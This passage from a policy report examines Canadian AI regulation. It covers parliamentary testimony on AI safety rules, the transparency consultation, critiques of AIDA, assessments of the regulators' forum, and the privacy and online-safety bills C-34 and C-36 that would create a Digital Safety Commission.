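In September 2025, the House ethics committee began studying the challenges of AI and its regulation. Several witnesses wanted binding rules specific to AI, mostly because they feared harms much more serious than those the forum's members deal with.

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, said in December 2025 that no legally binding AI safety rules protected consumers or humanity as a whole. He and Alfour wanted Canada to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at all relevant tasks, and to negotiate an international ban. Alfour compared AI with nuclear power and biotechnology, where developers must meet safety standards and submit to inspections.

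In February 2026 two representatives of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced technology, asked the committee for independent testing of AI products before companies release them. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said that Canada had "less regulation on AI than on sandwiches", because a café must satisfy a health inspector while a company can sell a chatbot to children without a prior test. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wanted developers to state a product's purpose and show an outside authority that it serves that purpose safely, as drug companies must.

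Tegmark's comparison leaves out the privacy law that the OPC later applied to ChatGPT and Grok, but he is largely right about testing before sale. The OPC investigated both products after their release, and no member of the forum has a general power to keep an unsafe AI system off the market.

AIDA would have met these demands only in part. Its 2023 amendments required developers of general-purpose systems to test their safeguards and obtain a third-party assessment before release, but did not require a regulator's approval. The bill also did not prohibit superintelligence. Approval also poses a technical difficulty. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told the same meeting that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Tegmark accepted that developers could not yet offer guarantees against the worst outcomes.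 A strict requirement for proof of safety would therefore keep the most capable general systems out of Canada for now, which Tegmark regards as an advantage.

The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology made a more conventional proposal in an interim report in mid-2026. It urged the government to develop a comprehensive legal framework for AI, with risk-based testing before deployment and an independent regulator to enforce it. The framework would incorporate and modernise existing laws such as PIPEDA. AIDA would not have created an independent regulator, since its Commissioner would have stayed inside the industry department.

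The House committee has been slower. In April 2026 its chair blamed competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship for delaying the study (The Wire Report, *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee*, 2026), and the committee does not appear to have issued a report on it. Legree reported on 1 December that MPs from several parties were interested in a separate standing committee on AI (*MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda*, 2026).

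The government meanwhile opened a consultation on transparency in July 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* asks what to do in five areas:

- detecting and identifying AI-generated content
- letting people know when they are dealing with an AI system
- giving people consistent and understandable information about AI systems
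- tracking serious incidents
- tracking the activity of AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions for their users

AIDA or its amendments included rules on the first four areas. The government is in effect asking again about duties it proposed in 2022 and 2023, this time without a bill. Legislation is one option, alongside standards, voluntary guidance and conditions on government purchases. The paper leaves open whether further action is needed. Even if the government acted in all five areas, better information would not give a regulator the power to stop a harmful system. The department acknowledges that transparency "will not address all AI-related risks".

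### Objections to AIDA as the standard

The comparison so far is generous to AIDA, because it compares a bill that never took effect with laws whose weaknesses are well known. On paper, AIDA filled most of the gaps in the table, but how well it would have done so in practice depended on unwritten regulations and an office that did not exist. Businesses had complained about this vagueness, and the 2023 list of classes only partly addressed their complaints.

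Civil society groups were dissatisfied too. In its *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, OpenMedia proposed fixes for the bill's "most glaring shortcomings" in case the House industry committee insisted on going ahead. OpenMedia asked for continuing review and consultation, stronger protection of human rights, and independent oversight and enforcement. Industry and civil society critics wanted different things, but neither thought the bill was ready.

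Another objection is the cost to industry, which nobody can estimate without the regulations. Aguirre told MPs that safety rules would help business, because people do not adopt systems they distrust. The Senate social affairs committee cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which only 34% of Canadians were willing to trust AI. The survey does not show that a law like AIDA would have increased trust.

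The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but in November 2025 the EU proposed delaying its requirements for high-risk systems until standards were ready, or until August 2028 at the latest. According to the OPC's notes, this would postpone the main requirements without necessarily changing them, and Canada could still use the EU law as a model. The proposed delay does show that most of the work remains after a standalone law passes.

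Some people who worry about AI would therefore start with existing regulators or general laws. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, told the House committee in January 2026 that giving current regulators more resources could be a much faster way to protect people, and possibly a more effective one. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI Strategy Task Force Final Report*, by a member of the government's expert task force, recommends policies, most of which the government could carry out through amended versions of two earlier bills on online harms and consumer privacy. Under this approach, regulators would still get the new powers they need, but through laws that are not specific to AI.

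These objections weaken the case for reviving AIDA as it was, but they give much less support to relying on coordination alone, since extra resources and amended statutes have to come from the government or Parliament.

### Assessments of the forum and signs of its influence

There is little independent evaluation of the forum. The most direct assessment is *Collaborative Oversight*, an essay on the CRTC's website by Dana Cramer, a doctoral candidate at Toronto Metropolitan University and York University. The essay compares five national forums using public information and theories of governance.

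| Country | Launched | Public reporting, according to Cramer |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2020 | Own website, with policy papers and research; the most open of the five |
| Netherlands | 2021 | Some material on various government pages |
| Ireland | 2022 | No website; the least open |
| Australia | 2022 | Own website, with publications and contact details |
| Canada | 2023 | Notices on various government pages |

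Cramer valued the forums as places where regulators learn from each other, but found that none of the five had yet produced joint regulation. She thought the Canadian forum's reliance on terms of reference could limit its "teeth". The one cited memorandum of understanding between its members covers the anti-spam law and does not include the Copyright Board. A broader memorandum would help less than Cramer suggests, because the anti-spam arrangement has legal backing that no memorandum could supply.

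She also questioned the forums' interest in AI, arguing that they would do better to concentrate on the business models of the companies they already regulate than on a particular technology. This advice fits the members' legal powers, but following it would take the forum further from AIDA's functions. Her research predates the forum's papers on synthetic media and AI principles, so her criticism applies to its early years.

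Britain is the best test of how far a stronger forum can go, and the evidence there is discouraging. In September 2026, six years after the British forum began, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators dealt with some AI harms but "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", leaving some victims without redress (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for new legislation and a single AI regulator (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). He also said that no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose, so he was not simply recommending the European model.

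In finance, too, membership of a forum does not guarantee that a regulator will use its powers. The British forum, unlike Canada's, includes a financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Yet in January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the Authority, the Bank of England and the government were "not doing enough" about AI risks in financial services, according to BLG's *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

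In Canada, most signs of the forum's influence come from its members. The OPC used the forum's definition of deepfakes in its Grok findings, and Dufresne's briefing notes cite the synthetic media paper to explain how privacy law applies. Patterson points out that the Competition Bureau's 2024 discussion paper on AI gave prominence to its work with the OPC and the CRTC. Government and parliamentary documents contain fewer signs of it. The transparency consultation's review of current policy covers the voluntary code, the Safety Institute and the Standards Council of Canada, but not the forum. None of the seven recommendations in the Senate social affairs committee's interim report mentions the forum.

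## The case for a single digital regulator, and what it would mean for the forum

The government wants Parliament to create a new regulator with binding powers over online safety and private-sector privacy, rather than revive AIDA. The proposed Commission would take over the OPC's work on companies and also supervise AI chatbots. It would fill some of the gaps the forum cannot, and change who needs to be in the forum.

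### The two bills and where they stand

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, dated 10 June 2026, would set up the regulator, called the Digital Safety Commission, and place a duty of care on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) explains that these services would need a digital safety plan that protects children, and the regulator would judge whether the plan was good enough. Until a social media service had an approved plan, it would have to bar users under 16 from holding accounts.

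The required contents of a chatbot's safety plan are still unsettled. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised the House of Commons heritage committee that the bill should require safety plans to cover addictive design, recommender systems, content moderation and interactive safeguards. The bill leaves many other issues to later regulations. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a prominent critic of the proposed regulator, raised this concern with the same committee on 1 December in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026). Critics of AIDA had made the same complaint about it.

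Bill C-36 followed on 15 June. It would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, give the regulator its longer name, and make it responsible for enforcing the new rules. The law firm Fasken (2026) points out that the bill contains no standalone AI regulation, and that tying privacy reform to AIDA had slowed Bill C-27.

Neither bill is law. The House debated C-34 in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left on 5 December and will turn to amendments in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister responsible, Marc Miller, can largely decide which amendments pass. By late August, C-36 had received only first reading, and the Parliament of Canada had recorded no second-reading debate.

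The order matters because C-34 would enact the statute that creates the regulator, and C-36 would amend that statute. If Parliament passed only C-34, the regulator would presumably handle only online safety, and the OPC would keep its authority over businesses.

### Automated decisions

*Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, from fixed rules to neural networks. The bill would require companies to publish a general account of how they use such systems to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on people.

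An affected person could also ask for an explanation, which the company would normally have to provide within 30 days. The company would have to identify the type of personal information used, where it came from, and the reasons or main factors behind the outcome. The person could then make written representations to an employee able to review the outcome, although the bill does not require the employee to change it.

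This would help the woman whom a bank's AI system ranked below equally qualified men, because the bill covers job applicants at federally regulated employers. She could learn which factors counted against her, but the explanation would concern only her own case, so it would probably not reveal the bias. The bill would let companies re-identify people in de-identified data to test a model's fairness, but it would not require such tests. An applicant to a shop in Toronto would probably have no right to an explanation, because the bill does not cover provincially regulated employers' hiring records.

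### Orders and penalties

One member of the Commission would become the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner ("the new commissioner") and investigate companies, either after a complaint or on the commissioner's own initiative. Enforcement would then go through these steps:

1. If the new commissioner has reasonable grounds to believe that a company has broken the law, they serve a notice that can propose an order, a penalty or both.
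2. The company and the complainant have 30 days to ask the Commission for a review. The new commissioner cannot hear it.
3. If nobody asks for a review, the Commission makes the order as proposed. Otherwise it can confirm, change or cancel the proposal.
4. Either side can appeal the Commission's decision to the Federal Court.

In urgent cases the new commissioner could propose an interim order, and the company would have as little as 10 days to respond. The OPC had no such power when xAI refused to suspend Grok's image generator. However, the Commission could file a contested order with the Federal Court for enforcement only if the company did not appeal or lost its appeal, so a company could probably still delay enforcement by appealing. Disobeying an order made after a review would be an offence, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), the department's statement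 on how the bill affects Charter rights.

The maximum penalty for all violations found in one investigation would be the greater of $10 million and 3% of the company's gross global revenue. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's New Privacy Regulator* (2026) notes that fines for the most serious offences could reach the greater of $25 million and 5% of that revenue. AIDA proposed the same maximum fines for companies. Under C-34, the regulator could also impose multi-million-dollar fines on online services.

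The penalties do not cover every duty. A company could face one for failing to publish its general account of automated decisions, but not for refusing to explain a particular decision. In that case, the Commission would have to order the company to explain. A company would also avoid a penalty if it showed due diligence or was complying with an approved certification program on the point at issue.

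### What AIDA would have covered and the bills would not

The two bills would supply parts of AIDA's functions, mostly for chatbots and for AI that uses personal information.

| AIDA function | What the bills would provide | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Safety plans for major chatbots; privacy impact assessments before some uses of personal information and before sending it abroad | A general duty to assess high-impact systems, including for bias |
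| Public description | A general account of significant automated decisions about people | Descriptions of other high-impact systems |
| Notice of harm | Reports of serious privacy breaches, much as under PIPEDA | A general duty to report physical, economic or other harm from AI |
| Orders and audits | Binding orders and audits on the handling of personal information; supervision of chatbot safety | The power to halt a dangerous system outside those two areas |
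| AI and Data Commissioner | A commissioner for privacy and consumer data | An official responsible for AI as such |
| Penalties and offences | Penalties under the privacy and online safety rules | AIDA's general offences, such as knowingly releasing a seriously harmful system |

The audit power comes closest to AIDA's. The new commissioner could audit a company if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the privacy rules or was likely to, and could make it pay for a report by an approved third party. The minister could have used a similar power under AIDA over a high-impact system that involved no personal information, such as one that controls industrial machinery. Neither bill would give the Commission a general power over such systems.

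### The argument for one regulator

Supporters say privacy and online safety now overlap too much for separate regulators. Officials who briefed reporters on C-36 gave children's data as an example, according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator*. A platform designed for a child's age would collect less of the child's information, so its design affects both safety and privacy. The government also expects a single regulator to handle age checks and deepfakes more coherently.

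McCarthy Tétrault finds this practical case strong. The firm describes a social platform that verifies ages, recommends content automatically and targets advertising with children's data. A single regulator could look at all of this together, issue one set of guidance and spare companies some parallel investigations.

The proposed Commission would have two clear advantages over the forum. It could order a company to change its conduct, and its staff could presumably pass evidence about a chatbot from an online safety case to a privacy case more easily than two separate agencies can. However, the bill keeps some internal barriers. The new commissioner could not normally open a case based on what a company had shown the Commission about its privacy management program.

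But the Commission would cover only part of the overlap. McCarthy Tétrault lists competition, consumer protection and cybersecurity among the fields that intersect with privacy. The Competition Bureau would still enforce competition law, so a dispute about a pricing algorithm that relied on personal data would involve two agencies.

### The dispute over the Privacy Commissioner

Karadeglija reports that experts disagree about the plan. Geist argues in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* that it would overload the Commission. Its five cabinet-appointed members would supervise both content and safety on the largest platforms and how organisations across the country handle personal information. Most of the privacy work has little to do with social media or chatbots, because the law also covers banks, airlines, insurers and retailers.

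His more serious objection is that the new commissioner would be less independent. The current Privacy Commissioner is an Agent of Parliament, whom both houses confirm and who reports directly to them. Under C-36, that office would keep responsibility only for the Privacy Act, which covers federal institutions, and a member of the Commission chosen by cabinet would lead on private-sector privacy. McCarthy Tétrault, which is more favourable to the plan, agrees that this would reduce independence. Cabinet would have more control over appointing and dismissing the commissioner, who would have no fixed term and would report through a minister who could direct some of the commissioner's actions.

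OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* adds that the Commission would report to Evan Solomon, who is also supposed to attract foreign AI investment. The bill itself lets cabinet choose the minister, with the Minister of Industry as the default. It also directs the Commission to consider economic growth, innovation and trade obligations where relevant, alongside the sensitivity of the information and the interests of children. McCarthy Tétrault thinks these factors could make enforcement more proportionate. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reports that OpenMedia also asked MPs to strengthen the Commission's independence in its November testimony on C-34.

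The main reply is that independence from government matters most when a regulator investigates the government. The OPC would continue to do that. McCarthy Tétrault notes that the OPC is currently the only Agent of Parliament that directly oversees the private sector. Solomon and his officials say that the Privacy Commissioner would focus on how the federal government handles personal information. Companies could also challenge the Commission's decisions in the Federal Court.

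This reply is reasonable for a bank or a shop but weaker for an AI company that sells to the state. The facial recognition company Clearview AI, for example, offered its services to Canadian police. Although C-36 would merge two regulatory jobs, it would split the work in a similar case between the Commission, which would investigate the company, and the OPC, which would investigate any federal police force that used the product.

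Geist says, as far as he can tell, no democratic peer country has its online harms regulator oversee private-sector privacy. Britain and Australia have separate regulators for the two. The British regulators issue joint statements on shared problems such as age checks, and the Australian ones signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2026. Geist also asks whether the change could endanger the European Union's finding that Canadian privacy protection is adequate. That finding makes it easier for businesses to transfer personal data from Europe, and it requires an independent data protection authority.

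His comparison partly supports coordination. Parliament could give the OPC the new powers and let it work with an online safety regulator, as its British and Australian counterparts do. That would address most of the complaints about weak enforcement without the loss of independence, though companies would still face two regulators.

Dufresne's reaction was more favourable than Geist's. According to VinciWorks' *Canada's privacy overhaul creates a digital super-regulator*, he welcomed the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right, the emphasis on children's interests, the stronger enforcement powers and the new requirements for privacy impact assessments. These points concern the content of the rules, so welcoming them does not mean he supported moving enforcement to another body, and he had asked for order-making powers for his own office.

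### What the forum would become

If both bills pass, the OPC would lose most of its reason for belonging to the forum. The other three members regulate businesses or the markets they operate in, and the forum's papers are mainly about what companies do with AI. The OPC could still contribute what it learns from federal departments, but it could no longer investigate commercial AI products like ChatGPT or Grok.

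The Commission would be the natural replacement, but it could join only if all existing members agreed. The OPC would therefore have a say in whether to admit the body that had taken over its work.

Agencies would still need to coordinate. For the face cream advertisement with a cloned singer, the Commission would replace the OPC on consent and might look at how a large platform had handled the video. The other three agencies' roles would not change, so the singer could have to deal with as many agencies as before.

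C-36 would, however, give some of this coordination a legal basis that the forum has never had. Section 80 would allow the Commission to make agreements with the CRTC and the Commissioner of Competition to coordinate their work, handle complaints of mutual interest, do research and set procedures for sharing information. The Commission could then send them information relevant to their duties if they kept it confidential and used it only for the purpose for which it was originally disclosed.

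The section permits but does not require these agreements. It does not name the Copyright Board or the OPC, so cabinet would have to add them by regulation before the Commission could use the section to share information with them. Whether the Competition Bureau could send its own files in return depends on the Competition Act, which C-36 would also amend. A Commissioner of Competition once told MPs that two-way sharing under an earlier privacy bill would be "positive", according to openparliament.ca.

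C-34 would require the regulator to consult the Privacy Commissioner about age verification, but Geist reports that the government plans to repeal this requirement once privacy moves to the Commission.

The Commission, the CRTC and the Bureau might deal with each other directly under section 80, leaving the forum little to do beyond shared research. Or they might use the forum to prepare their agreements and to keep the Copyright Board and the OPC involved. Direct agreements seem more likely for investigations, because the forum would add nothing to the legal power to share files. The forum would be more useful for joint guidance, where the Copyright Board's knowledge matters and nobody needs to exchange confidential material.

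### The transition

BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"* reports that establishing the Commission could take up to 18 months after royal assent, followed by a phased transition. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that Conservative MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more to be appointed and start making regulations or orders.

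The new privacy rules could take even longer. Cabinet would choose when they take effect, and Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives the expected date as about 2030. Until then, the OPC would continue to enforce PIPEDA. C-34 may take effect sooner, and its ban on accounts for under-16s could begin before the regulator is ready to approve safety plans. Laidlaw advised MPs to delay the ban until the regulator is ready.

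The forum's present members would therefore remain the main federal regulators for most business uses of AI for perhaps three more years. The wait could weaken the OPC. Its ChatGPT investigation took three years, and an equally long one that began in mid-2027 would end in 2030, about when the office might lose its authority over businesses. A company under investigation would then have a reason to delay, and specialists might hesitate to join an office that was about to shrink. These effects are speculative, but the OPC has done most of the members' enforcement work on AI, so a slowdown there would matter more than one at the other three agencies.
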